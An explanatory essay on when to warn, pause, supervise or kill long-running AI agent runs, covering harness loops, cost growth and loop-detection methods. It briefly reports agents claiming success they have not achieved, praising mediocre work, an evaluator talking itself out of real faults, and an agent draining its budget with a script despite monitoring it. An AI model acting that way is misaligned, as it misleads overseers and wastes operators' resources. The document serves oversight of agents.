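# When to return an autonomous AI agent to supervision or stop it, and why easy success is a warning sign

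## What a long agent run is and how people intervene in it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and send requests to other systems. A person sets a task, and the agent works towards it by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Small tasks need two or three of these steps, while large ones go on for hours. In *Follow a goal*, OpenAI tells users of its coding agent Codex that it can work for many hours without a check-in, and that they can think of such a job as a background task they don't need to monitor.

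During those hours, an unattended agent can waste money, retry the same failed idea, drift to a different task, or report success when it hasn't succeeded. Someone then has to decide whether to intervene, on what evidence, and how forcefully.

### From the first instruction to the last round

An agent run is one continuous attempt at a task. The model only produces text, which can't change anything on a computer by itself. The program around the model, called the harness, sends it the task, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, keeps the history and can halt the run. These actions go through tools, which are functions the harness provides, such as running a shell command or reading a file.

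*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final message or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each pass through this cycle is a round, and the rounds continue until the model writes a final message.

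Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent asked to fix the failing tests in one file. In round one the agent runs the tests, and three fail. In round two it reads the source file and the test file. In round three it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In round four it reports the fix in a short text, and the run ends because that text contains no tool call.

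Companies usually say "turn" instead of "round", but they use the word in two senses. In that example, Anthropic counts each round as a turn. Bolin uses "turn" for the whole path from a request to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic also uses the longer sense when it documents `/goal`, a command that keeps its Claude Code agent working until a stated condition holds. A limit of 20 turns may therefore mean 20 rounds or many more, so it's worth checking which sense applies before leaving an agent running overnight.

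Every round makes the history longer, because each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one. The total amount of text sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, as Bolin concedes, although caching avoids most of the repeated computation. The history also has to fit in the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. As it nears that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process, and advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness includes with every request. Without such a file, an agent several hours into a run may be working from a summary of what its operator asked for.

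A run may end with a check, which is the test, score or judge that decides whether the task counts as done. The basic loop has no check, and the run ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is finished. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) object that the dominant agent frameworks treat the agent's report that it has finished as the outcome. They want a check whose code the agent cannot change, and which judges the work without reading the agent's account of it.

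The evaluator behind `/goal` meets only part of that standard. Each time the agent stops, a smaller model reads the conversation and classifies the goal condition as met, not yet met, or impossible. It doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the working agent has put into the conversation. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, a programmer's account of running five to ten agents a day, Osmani (2026) cautions that the evaluator is not a judge of the work's quality.

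### An invented overnight run

The later arguments use an invented example so that its numbers stay fixed. An operator (the person or supervising agent that directs and follows a run) has a slow program. In the evening she tells an agent to make it faster without changing what it computes, then goes to bed. A test suite checks the agent's changes.

Twenty earlier runs on comparable tasks took 40 to 90 rounds, with a median of 60. They cost $20 to $60 each and made the program 1.5 to 3 times faster. These runs are her reference class, the group she uses to judge what cost, duration and result are normal.

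Real instructions look much like hers. Osmani gives one in which an agent must rework part of a web page until it scores at least 92 on a standard performance tool and its main content loads in under 1.8 seconds.

### How a run ends without an intervention

A run ends successfully when the check passes. It can also end by reaching a limit on rounds or spending, though Anthropic's kit for building agents sets neither limit by default. The harness adds up the cost after each model response arrives, so a run can exceed its spending limit by the price of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

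A run can also hit fatal errors, which another round won't fix. For `/goal`, Anthropic lists a failed login, an exhausted credit balance, a history too long even for compaction, and a model that is no longer available. A dropped connection is not fatal, and the harness retries automatically.

These endings need different names in the record. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, proposes success, no-op (there was nothing to do), blocked, stalled and exhausted, with the rule that an error or a spent budget never counts as success. He read fifty publicly shared specifications for agent loops and found that 74% name their end states. Because this is one reader's coding of one catalogue, it shows a habit among people who publish specifications but is weak evidence about people who don't. Some systems have no effective ending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) uses the term "infinite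 agentic loop" for a feedback path that keeps triggering costly actions with no working bound. In one example from real code, a search routine continues for as long as the model's output calls for another search.

Unlike all of these, an intervention changes the course of a run that would otherwise have continued, because something in the run suggests trouble. A $60 spending limit is not an intervention in this sense, because it would stop the run at $60 even if the run were going well. Early practice blurred this distinction. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) lists "the agent completes the task" and "the agent gives up" alongside "the agent gets stuck repeating nearly identical commands" in its rules for concluding a run. The last of these is an intervention, because the stuck agent would have carried on if nobody had noticed and stopped it.

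### Warning, pause, supervised operation, kill

Interventions form a ladder, and the rungs differ in how much freedom the agent loses.

A warning is a message that the operator or the harness adds to the history, such as "the last six rounds changed nothing; try a different part of the program." The agent keeps its tools and permissions, and the warning's effect depends on how the model responds. An alert sent only to the operator's phone is not a warning in this sense, because it does not affect the run.

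During a pause, the harness starts no new round until someone resumes the run, and files and history stay as they are. OpenAI provides commands to pause and resume a goal, and Anthropic's kit restores the full earlier context when a user resumes a session. Unlike supervision, a pause stops the agent completely, but it is temporary and takes away no authority. Stopping the model may not stop a long command that the agent has already launched in the background.

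In supervised operation, the run continues, but a person must approve the agent's actions, or a specified class of them, before they take effect. The permission settings in Anthropic's kit can be used to set this up. In the default mode, a call to any tool the developer has not approved in advance goes to an approval step, and the harness refuses the call if there is no such step. A looser mode allows file edits without approval but still requires it for most other commands. When someone refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another way or reports that it cannot proceed.

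Macedo distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves consequential actions before they happen, from a human "on the loop", who watches a dashboard and steps in on exceptions. Only the first arrangement is supervised operation. Human approval appears in 36% of his fifty loops, mostly where an action is destructive, financial or visible outside the organisation.

Killing a run ends it permanently. The operator withdraws the agent's access and does not intend to resume from the current state. Closing the terminal window does not kill the run if the agent's credentials still work or a colleague can reopen the session with its history intact. The files may still be worth keeping for inspection.

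### Two meanings of "rolling back"

Engineers use "roll back" to mean both reducing an agent's autonomy and restoring files. The two operations are independent, so an operator who confuses them may believe she has fixed something she hasn't.

Suppose that by round 50 the overnight agent has badly rewritten one module. The operator can restore the module to its version from round 40, which is called state rollback, but the agent keeps its full autonomy and may make the same edit again in round 51. She can also move the run to supervised operation, which requires her approval for every later edit but leaves the bad module in place. She may well want to do both.

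State rollback doesn't refund money or recall a message that the agent has sent. It also leaves the run's history unchanged, so the model keeps reading a record of edits that no longer exist in the files, unless someone adds a note or starts a new run.

### Signal, threshold, criterion, action

People tend to use "the alarm" for four things that should be distinguished. A signal is something observable in a run that indicates a higher chance of trouble, such as the amount spent so far. A threshold is the value at which the signal is treated as a warning, say $60, the most that any of the twenty earlier runs cost. An action is the response, such as pausing the run. A criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, that combines the three, such as pausing the run if spending passes $60 and the program is still less than 1.5 times faster.

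Osmani's web-page instruction requires each turn to improve at least one reported measurement, and requires the agent to abort after two consecutive turns without improvement. This rule is a criterion, with the change in the measurements as its signal, two such turns as its threshold, and stopping as its action. The instruction also sets a limit of ten turns, which is an ordinary stopping condition because it applies however well the work is going.

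Keeping the signal, the threshold and the action separate helps when an alarm turns out to be wrong, because a fault in each needs a different fix. The signal may be worthless, or it may be good but have its threshold in the wrong place or trigger an action too drastic for the evidence.

### Why the criteria come before the run

Someone who has invested in a run judges it leniently. By four in the morning, the operator has spent $55 and several hours of attention, and may have promised a colleague a faster program by breakfast. One more round seems minor by comparison. This is the sunk-cost pattern, in which people continue because of what they have already put in. Applying it to people who supervise agents is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

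The direct evidence concerns models. In an engineer's account, published by Anthropic, of building a harness for applications that take hours to write, agents confidently praised their own work even when a human could see that it was mediocre. Having a separate model grade the work did not immediately fix this. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then argued against its own findings and approved the work. The engineer revised its instructions over several rounds. The harness also required the building agent and the evaluator to agree on what "done" meant before coding began, and the evaluator failed any work that fell below a hard threshold on even one criterion. The harness produced better results than a single agent working alone, but cost over twenty times as much. The comparison was between whole set-ups, so it doesn't isolate the effect of agreeing in advance on what "done"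 meant.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give a different reason, which would hold even for a perfectly impartial operator. Sometimes the failure alone doesn't show what the right action is. Suppose a check stops because it cannot read a file. If the agent produced the file, the agent should be told and try again. If the file is the check's own reference data, which the agent may not touch, retrying is useless and the run should stop. The unreadable file can be identical in both cases, so the right action depends on a declaration, made before the run, of which files the agent is responsible for. Before Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote this rule down, twenty-four of their own checking programs wrongly ended runs over broken output that the agent could have repaired.

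A criterion can be badly chosen, and an operator who notices this at four in the morning doesn't have to follow it. But if it is written down, she has to override it knowingly, and she can check the next day whether she was right.

### The four signals

For the overnight run, four signals would give the operator grounds to step in:

- Spending outruns progress: the bill keeps climbing while the program gets hardly any faster.
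- The agent's output repeats itself, with the same commands or edits coming round again and the same results.
- A fresh evaluator, meaning a person or model that judges the work from the task and the result without having followed the run, disagrees with the operator about whether the work is good.
- Success comes unexpectedly quickly: the tests pass after a handful of rounds, and the program is faster by far more than any of the twenty earlier runs managed.

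## Spending that grows faster than progress

An agent's bill climbs more and more steeply even when the run is healthy. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, for both what the model reads and what it writes. Each prompt repeats the whole history, so the model reads more each round. An operator who doesn't know how much growth to expect will either be alarmed by normal runs or get used to ignoring the bill.

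### The arithmetic of a growing history

Suppose each round adds c tokens to the history. Round 1 reads c tokens, round 2 reads 2c, and round n reads nc. Over the whole run the model reads

c + 2c + … + nc = c · n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

With c = 2,000, the model reads 3.66 million tokens over 60 rounds and 14.5 million over 120, so doubling the rounds roughly quadruples the reading. In round 120 alone it reads 240,000 tokens, as many as in the first fifteen rounds combined. The tokens the model writes also add to the bill, but only in proportion to the number of rounds.

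In real runs, some steps add much more to an agent's history than others. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a system that forecasts an agent's token use while it works, gives an exact rule for how many extra tokens the model later reads. If an earlier stretch of the run adds g tokens to the history, and a later stretch contains n calls to the model, the model reads n × g extra tokens during the later stretch. For example, when an agent prints a 20,000-token test log in round 5 of a 60-round run, the model rereads that log in each of the 55 remaining rounds, for a total of 1.1 million tokens, even if nothing after round 5 depends on it.

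### Caching, summaries and helper agents

Caching reduces this cost, but the cost still grows faster than the number of rounds. The provider stores the processed form of recent text and charges less when a new prompt begins with the same text. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices paid for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.125 per million of cached input. At those prices, and with perfect caching, the reading costs $0.59 instead of $4.58 in the 60-round run above, and $2.09 instead of $18.15 in the 120-round run. Doubling the rounds still multiplies the cost by about 3.5.

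How sharply spending curves upward depends on the price of each type of token. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that cached reading was the largest cost in every phase of the work. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found a different split with Kimi K3, where output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. When output dominates the cost, spending should grow almost in line with the number of rounds, so a sharp upward bend would need another explanation.

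If the harness summarises the history to keep it at a fixed W tokens, n rounds read n × W tokens, so total reading grows only linearly. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives an example in which each turn adds 500 tokens and the limit is 4,000. Sending the full history takes about 6 times as much reading as keeping to the limit over 100 turns, and about 13 times as much over 200. *ReConMem* (2026) provides supporting measurements from a memory system that recalls only the relevant parts of a long conversation about a code repository. The system's token use per turn less than doubled between turn 10 and turn 60. Harnesses that compact the history only when it nears the limit should instead produce a sawtooth, with the cost per round rising until each compaction and then dropping. The round straight after a compaction can be expensive, because the rewritten history no longer matches the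 cached copy.

Shortening an agent's history doesn't always save money. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, studied 200 runs in which agents searched for inputs that crash real C and C++ programs. They suspect that crude truncation of the history made two of their four agents repeat earlier analysis. They also tested four published methods for making agents more efficient, one of which compresses the history. The agent succeeded both with and without the method, and cost less with it, in only 24.4% of 160 paired comparisons. One method cut the main model's bill for Codex to about 0.61 times the baseline, but the auxiliary model's preprocessing raised the total to 1.15 times the baseline. Each combination ran only once per task, so the result of any single pair may be luck, but an operator has to add up every model's bill to know whether a method saves money.

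When agents can start other agents, token use can soon grow faster than the square of the number of rounds. Splitting a job can use fewer tokens, since two agents running 30 rounds each read 1.86 million tokens in total, about half as many as one agent running 60. But if helpers can start helpers of their own, the number of agents grows geometrically. If every agent starts b others, and this continues for d generations, there are 1 + b + b² + … + b^d agents. With b = 3 and d = 4, that is 121 agents, each with its own growing history. An operator who watches only the main agent's tokens will miss this growth, so the total for a query should include every helper's calls, as it does in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026).

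### What counts as too much

Spending is a warning sign only when it exceeds what context growth and the reference class explain, or when spending per unit of progress rises.

The operator compares the run's cost with what earlier runs had cost by the same round, and expresses the difference as a ratio. Smékal found that the dollar spread between repeated runs grows almost exactly in proportion to their average cost, so a $20 overrun means a lot on a task that usually costs $10 and very little on one that usually costs $200.

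The earlier runs should also use the same model. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. Human estimates of difficulty are a poor substitute for comparable earlier runs. Expert ratings of how long a task would take a developer correlated only weakly with actual token use (rank correlation 0.32), and 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under fifteen minutes.

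To calculate the cost per unit of progress, the operator divides the spending since the last checkpoint by the progress since then, measured in something countable such as tests passing, pages converted or seconds saved. This ratio is misleading early in a run, because agents legitimately spend a lot before they make measurable progress. In the Sonnet 4.5 runs, set-up and exploration took about 40% of all rounds. The ratio is also misleading when it covers only one round. Bai and colleagues traced a single run of 31 rounds and found cost spikes wherever the agent wrote a script or brought in new material by reading files or running tests. These are ordinary parts of the job, so the ratio should cover several rounds.

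### Sixteen thousand runs on the same 500 tasks

The best evidence that extra spending often brings no progress comes from the same experiment. Bai and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that decide whether a fix works. They ran each of eight models from five developers four times on every problem, for a total of 16,000 runs. Every run used the same harness, which carried the full history forward unchanged.

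Total token use varied widely between runs on the same problem. The often-quoted difference of up to 30 times is the extreme. On average, the largest of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the smallest. Doubling from one run to the next is therefore fairly ordinary, while a tenfold increase would be strange. The spread was also wider on problems that used more tokens, where an operator would most like a reliable forecast.

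To test whether more expensive runs were more accurate, the researchers ranked each model's four runs on each problem by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens alone, accuracy fell at the higher levels. A very cheap run may therefore have stopped too soon, but past the middle of the range, using more tokens did not solve more problems.

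Judging from the records, some of the money went to repeated work. In the more expensive runs, agents much more often viewed or modified the same file again. Among the more expensive models, around half of all file actions were repeats, even on problems that every model solved. Bai and colleagues note that redundancy doesn't dominate every expensive run.

All eight models failed on 100 of the 500 problems. An ideal agent would notice that it was making no progress and stop early, but the models generally used more tokens on these problems than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi-K2. The researchers think the models probably lack a reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve. The unsolved problems were presumably also harder, which would account for some of the extra tokens, but the gap between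 models suggests that some came from continuing when they should have stopped.

A budget based on the agent's own estimate would cut off many healthy runs. The researchers let each model inspect the code and run commands, then had it estimate its token use without attempting the fix. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, and every model's estimates ran low, particularly for input tokens, which are most of the total. Estimating was also sometimes expensive. GPT-5.2 spent under 6% of the cost of the task on its estimate, while two of the older Claude models spent more than twice the cost of the task.

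### Forecasts from a trial run

Running the task once, cheaply, works much better than asking. Smékal ran Kimi K3 at three levels of thinking effort on five problems from SWE-bench Verified, each described in twelve ways, from a full specification to a bare error log. Fifteen repeats of each combination gave 2,700 runs. Repeats of the same set-up typically varied by a factor of 1.34 above or below the average, and no wording made them more consistent.

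The forecast uses four of the five tasks to estimate which combinations of wording and effort are relatively expensive. It then uses a single trial run on the fifth task, with a full specification and low effort, to estimate how expensive that task is overall. The trial run cost eleven cents and reduced the median prediction error from 161% to 36%. It also raised the correlation between predicted and actual spending from 0.08 to 0.72. Ten trial runs reduced the error only to 25%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the first.

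This is a small study, with one model and a cost pattern learned from only four tasks at a time. Its tasks were also short, with medians between 12 and 38 rounds. For a job that normally runs all night, a trial may take a lot of time and compute, and a trial on a small piece of the job may not predict the cost of the whole. Still, the result supports using a reference class, since even one real run on the task predicts its cost better than reasoning about it in advance.

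Forecasts also improve as the run goes on. In tests on 11,712 recorded runs, Ouyang and colleagues' system was on average 2.2% worse than the best rival method before a run began. Once calls to the model had finished and the system could update its forecast of the remaining cost, its error was 27.8% lower than the best rival's. An operator should therefore treat her first estimate as provisional and revise it after each round.

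### What a fixed cap can and can't do

A budget cap stops a run once spending reaches a set amount, whatever the agent has achieved. Every unattended run should have one, because it limits the loss without requiring a measure of progress or anyone's judgment during the run. But a cap is a poor way to detect trouble, since it treats a run that is about to finish the same as one that has been stuck for hours.

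Smékal found this by accident. His first limit of 60 rounds stopped 112 runs, and 108 of them succeeded when he reran them with a limit of 120. Most of the stopped agents had been working from sparse descriptions, which take more rounds. The model could nearly always solve these tasks, so raising the limit would help less on a harder set, but the result shows that a tight limit can stop many runs that would have succeeded.

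A cap can also stop an agent before it delivers anything. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents batches of between 2.6 and 5.6 million items to process, such as product listings from which they had to extract an attribute. Each run was limited to ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached input counting a tenth. That allowed at most two tokens per item, so the agent had to build something that used very few tokens, such as a small program, and apply it to the whole batch. Ten models attempted three tasks twice each. Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token budget, and eight of those had not delivered the required file of answers.

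The agents had tools for checking their remaining budget, and their instructions warned them that the harness would end the run at the limit. In one run, a summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentions monitoring the budget. The agent then launched a script that sent thousands of requests to the model one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. A monitor that adds up spending only between rounds would not have helped, because most of the money could be spent within a single tool call.

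Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the limit. The limit had ended some runs that were worth finishing and others that weren't. On a task of spotting machine-written text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929. On judging whether products matched a shopper's search, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 and still reached only about half the score it got when it judged the items one at a time.

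This is a reason to use the cap as a backstop and act on the signal well before the agent reaches it. Ouyang and colleagues tested a similar policy on recorded runs. Guided by their running forecasts, it used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs finish. They didn't stop any live agents, so the saving in practice is unproven. Smékal's forecasts had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the true cost in 90% of cases, so 1.9 times the forecast is a reasonable starting point for the cap on short coding tasks. It also makes sense to have the agent save a usable result early, so that the operator has something to use if the run reaches the cap.

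### Hard tasks cost more

An alarm on spending may mostly interrupt agents that are doing difficult work, because difficult work is expensive. Across the 500 problems, the ones that used more tokens also had lower success rates, probably because they were harder. An operator who applies the same dollar threshold to every task will get alarms on her hardest tasks and learn very little from them.

Comparing runs on the same problem greatly weakens the objection, because task difficulty is then fixed. Accuracy still did not improve with spending beyond the second-cheapest run. But the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, since two agents on the same task can end up in very different situations.

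*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 coding agents 26 tasks, each a series of 5 to 15 requests that build on the agent's own earlier code. At the same point in the series, failing attempts produced between 1.1 and 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones. The largest ratio, at the sixth request, is based on only 54 failures. Shen and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because a messy codebase left by the agent's earlier work may both increase token use and make failure more likely. In that case, cutting off the spending would not fix the codebase.

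I think this caution affects how the operator should respond to the signal more than whether she should investigate it. If a run is over budget because the task is hard, and it is still making progress, she should probably raise the budget. If the agent has made a mess of its own files, restoring an earlier state may help more than stopping the run or spending more on it. If more spending no longer produces progress, the run is in trouble whether the cause is difficulty or waste.

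The objection is strongest for tasks with no partial progress. An agent hunting for a single bug may show nothing for 80 rounds and then find it in round 81. Spending per unit of progress is infinite until then, so the operator can't use it to tell a search that will eventually succeed from a hopeless one. She can only compare the run with earlier ones and read what the agent has been trying.

### The overnight run at $55

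The overnight agent doesn't have that excuse, because the program's speed can be measured at any time. The shortest of the twenty earlier runs took 40 rounds and the longest took 90. If these were also the cheapest run, at $20, and the most expensive, at $60, then a cost curve with one part proportional to the number of rounds and another proportional to its square gives about $0.367n + $0.0033n² for n rounds. A run of 60 rounds would cost about $34.

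At four in the morning the operator has spent $55. If the agent is in round 84, the curve predicts $54, and the bill shows nothing except a long history. If the agent is in round 60, she has spent 1.6 times what the curve predicts. Ordinary variation could still account for that, so she looks at what the money has bought:

| Round | Spent so far | Curve predicts | Speed of program | Cost of each extra 0.1 since last row |
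|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $9 | $9 | 1.2 times the original | $4.50 |
| 40 | $24 | $20 | 1.35 times | $10 |
| 60 | $55 | $34 | 1.4 times | $62 |

Some rise in the last column is normal, because agents tend to find the easy improvements first. But even the worst result the earlier runs could have produced, $60 for a program 1.5 times as fast, averages $12 for each 0.1. The last twenty rounds cost five times that. It is a little unfair to the agent to compare a late stretch with a whole-run average, so she should use the same stretch of the earlier runs if she has the logs.

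The criterion from the evening before, to pause at $60 if the program is still less than 1.5 times faster, has not yet been met. A rule that paused the run at 1.5 times the curve's prediction if the last twenty rounds had gained less than 0.1 would have stopped it by round 60. How often such a rule would also stop good runs depends on the threshold and the other signals she combines it with.

Before she decides anything, she should find out what the agent spent the $31 on. If the model rereads a huge test log every round, she can easily fix that by telling the agent to send test output to a file and start again from a shorter history. If the agent started helper agents that she didn't know about, she should limit how many it may start. If it has been rereading and re-editing the same three modules since round 40, it has spent the money repeating work, which she could have caught sooner by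 comparing what it did in each round.

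## Repeated output and stalled progress

When an agent spends twenty rounds rereading and re-editing the same three modules, the harness can detect the repetition by comparing each round with its full record of earlier ones, which takes very little computation. But exact repetition is an unreliable sign that an agent is stuck, since it can also occur during normal work, and a stuck agent may never repeat itself exactly.

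### Five ways to make no progress

The simplest pattern is an agent repeating the same action with the same arguments. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts identical tool calls in three or more consecutive turns as repetitive. One model did this in 12.4% of its samples, in one case by typing "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal three times. This probably happens because a failed action changes nothing, so the next prompt contains almost nothing that would lead the model to a different choice. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) offers this explanation for an agent that had to open a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints. The agent did break out of its loops, but often only after using most of its permitted moves.

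An agent can also repeat the same content in different words. In the same evaluation, another model kept returning to a plan that had already failed. At turn 71 of one sample, it said it was giving up, then said so again instead of stopping.

In the third pattern, the agent switches back and forth between two states. The overnight agent might replace a list with a lookup table in round 44, find that the program is slower, restore the list in round 46, and bring back the table in round 49. This is more likely after the harness has compacted the history, because the summary may omit the first attempt. Two agents can also get stuck replying to each other. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports conversations of this kind between deployed agents that used up resources.

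An agent that has stopped making progress can still look active from outside. *When Agent Loops Stop Moving* is one developer's account of letting an agent run a hackathon project by itself. A scheduled "heartbeat" woke the agent to check announcements, build, commit code and write down lessons. At first it added features. Later it checked reply counts and a poll, then reported "HEARTBEAT_OK". Nothing had crashed and the heartbeat ran every time, but the project had stopped improving.

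The last pattern is the hardest to see. The agent does varied, sensible work, and the result stays the same.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detector counts identical tool calls. The harness converts each call's tool name and arguments into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical calls and almost always different otherwise, and looks for that hash among the recent ones. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the last 20 hashes and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. Its developers added this check after watching agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. Their older limits took many more rounds to trigger and counted any repeated use of a tool, even with different arguments.

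Which loops a harness catches depends on whether it counts repeated calls over a window or only in an unbroken streak. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts streaks, sending the agent a reminder after five identical calls and ending the run after eight identical failing ones. An agent alternating between two calls never builds a streak, so this rule misses it, while a window of 20 calls would contain each one ten times. Neither method detects a repeat if the agent changes one character of the command.

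A stricter rule also compares results. In *DeLoop* (2026), a step's signature is the pair

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ),

where aₜ is the tool call, κ removes differences in formatting, and oₜ is what the tool returned. A step is a repeat if its signature has appeared before. In one recorded run, an agent counting clusters of online servers made the same search three times without marking the server it had found. It got the same coordinates each time, so the second and third searches were repeats. If the same call returns something new, the rule doesn't count it. The weakness is that a result containing the time of day or a process number never matches an earlier one, so the harness has to strip such details first.

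The harness can also hash the files after each round. If the hash after round 49 equals the hash after round 44, the agent has undone its work in between, whatever commands it used. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a repeat from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state. File hashes miss stalls in which every edit changes something trivial, such as a comment. They also don't detect activity outside the files. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, readily turned short tasks into background processes with no end condition.

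Rewording calls for a comparison of texts. The evaluation that found the agent giving up at turn 71 measured word overlap, meaning the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. It treated consecutive reasoning steps as stagnant when the overlap exceeded 75%. A thorough paraphrase escapes this test, but may not escape a comparison of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If eₜ is the embedding of the text from round t, the distance from the previous round is

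dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Because a single small distance may be chance, the detector waits for several in a row. The number it waits for is called the patience window.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.06 and a patience window of two, so a loop stops after two consecutive distances below 0.06. In the paper's worked example, one model drafts and revises an answer to whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera (the correct answer is "no"), and another criticises each draft. The drafts grew from 16 words to 82, 110 and 162, and the distances between them were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The second distance below the threshold came at round 4, so the loop stopped there instead of running all six rounds. A later draft would have scored 0.66 for quality against 0.62 for the fourth,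 though a difference that small may be noise.

Comparing each text only with the one before it misses oscillation between two versions, because the two versions can be very different. It can also make an important change look like a stall. Correcting one digit in a long report hardly changes its embedding, even if that digit was the only error.

The remaining detector tracks only the check's score. It counts the rounds since the best score last improved and raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit. It detects all five patterns, but only after a delay, and it needs a task whose score can improve gradually.

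| Pattern | Identical calls in a window | Hash of the files | Distance between neighbouring texts | Check's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action, same arguments | Yes | Yes | Usually | Late |
| Same content, new words | No | Only if the files stay the same | Usually | Late |
| Oscillation | Yes, if the calls match exactly | Yes | No | Late |
| Idling | Often | Yes | Usually | Late |
| Varied work, same result | No | No | No | Yes |

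### The night the scores stopped improving

An account published by the technology company O'Reilly shows why the last column matters. Its author rented a graphics processor, gave an agent a script that trains a small language model, and went to bed. The agent could edit one file. Each experiment trained the model for five minutes, and the agent kept its change only if the model's score improved. By morning it had run 40 experiments, of which it kept nine and discarded 28, while three crashed. The model's error had fallen by 5.9%.

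Experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping. The author found in the logs that a linter, a program that tidies code, had been changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The agent checked the version it had committed, while the experiment ran the altered one. No error appeared, and the numbers looked plausible. The author estimates that this wasted about four hours of compute. Forty five-minute experiments take only three hours and twenty minutes, so the estimate must be loose or include a lot of time besides training.

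No repetition detector would have caught this, because the agent kept trying new ideas. A detector that tracked the score could have raised an alarm during the night, but it would have been hard to choose how many failures in a row should trigger it. The agent kept nine changes in 40 experiments, or 22.5%. If every experiment had that chance of success, any nine consecutive experiments in a healthy run would have about a 10% chance of all failing (0.775⁹ ≈ 0.10). To bring that chance below 5%, the operator would have to wait for twelve failures in a row.

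The right number of failures to allow depends heavily on the task. The set-up came from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose own run made 20 genuine improvements in 700 experiments. At that rate, a streak of about 103 failures would have a 5% probability of happening by chance. In both runs, improvements probably became rarer as the easy ones ran out, so these figures are too low for the later stages. The operator needs earlier runs to know how many failures in a row are normal.

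Before every experiment, the author plans to compare the hash of the file about to run with the hash of the committed version. This check takes three lines of code and would have exposed the linter's interference the first time it happened, long before any plateau.

### Loops that are visible in the code

Some endless repetition can be found before an agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop*, a July 2026 study of infinite agentic loops, examines feedback paths that have no effective limit, including those that only lengthen the stored history as well as those that trigger costly actions.

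Limiting each agent call may not limit the program as a whole. Suppose a program limits an agent to ten turns, has an evaluator judge the answer, and restarts the agent whenever the evaluator rejects it. The turn count resets with each restart, so the program can run forever even though every call stays within its limit.

The researchers built a tool, IAL-Scan, that looks for such paths in source code. It translates loops, model calls, tool calls and limits from eight agent frameworks into a common form, connects them in a graph and searches for cycles. For each cycle, it checks whether it contains a costly action and whether a limit governs the cycle itself. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.

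The researchers scanned 6,549 public repositories. In the default run, a model filtered 340 candidates down to 74 reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects, by reading the code. The most common confirmed failures were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations between agents without a limit on turns (14). In an assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returned an empty reply, the code added a message asking for a real one and tried again, with no limit on the number of retries.

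All six false alarms involved a limit that the tool had failed to trace. The tool also missed at least seven real failures that other methods found. Repeating the model's filtering step gave 68, 64 and 60 confirmed failures, so one scan does not find every failure. A confirmed failure is a loop that could run without end, not necessarily one that was seen doing so.

The study deliberately excludes stalls that can't be seen in source code. For example, an agent with a reasonable limit of 100 rounds may still spend 90 of them on useless ideas. The scan is therefore worth running before a job starts, but it can't replace the detectors that monitor the job while it runs.

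### What happens when software acts on the signal

Shrivastava tested his embedding detector on 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages. He generated six drafts for each question and applied every stopping rule to those same drafts, so random variation in the drafts couldn't explain differences between the rules. Compared with always running six rounds, the detector used 38% fewer tokens, and quality fell by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality scores came from another model and were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02.

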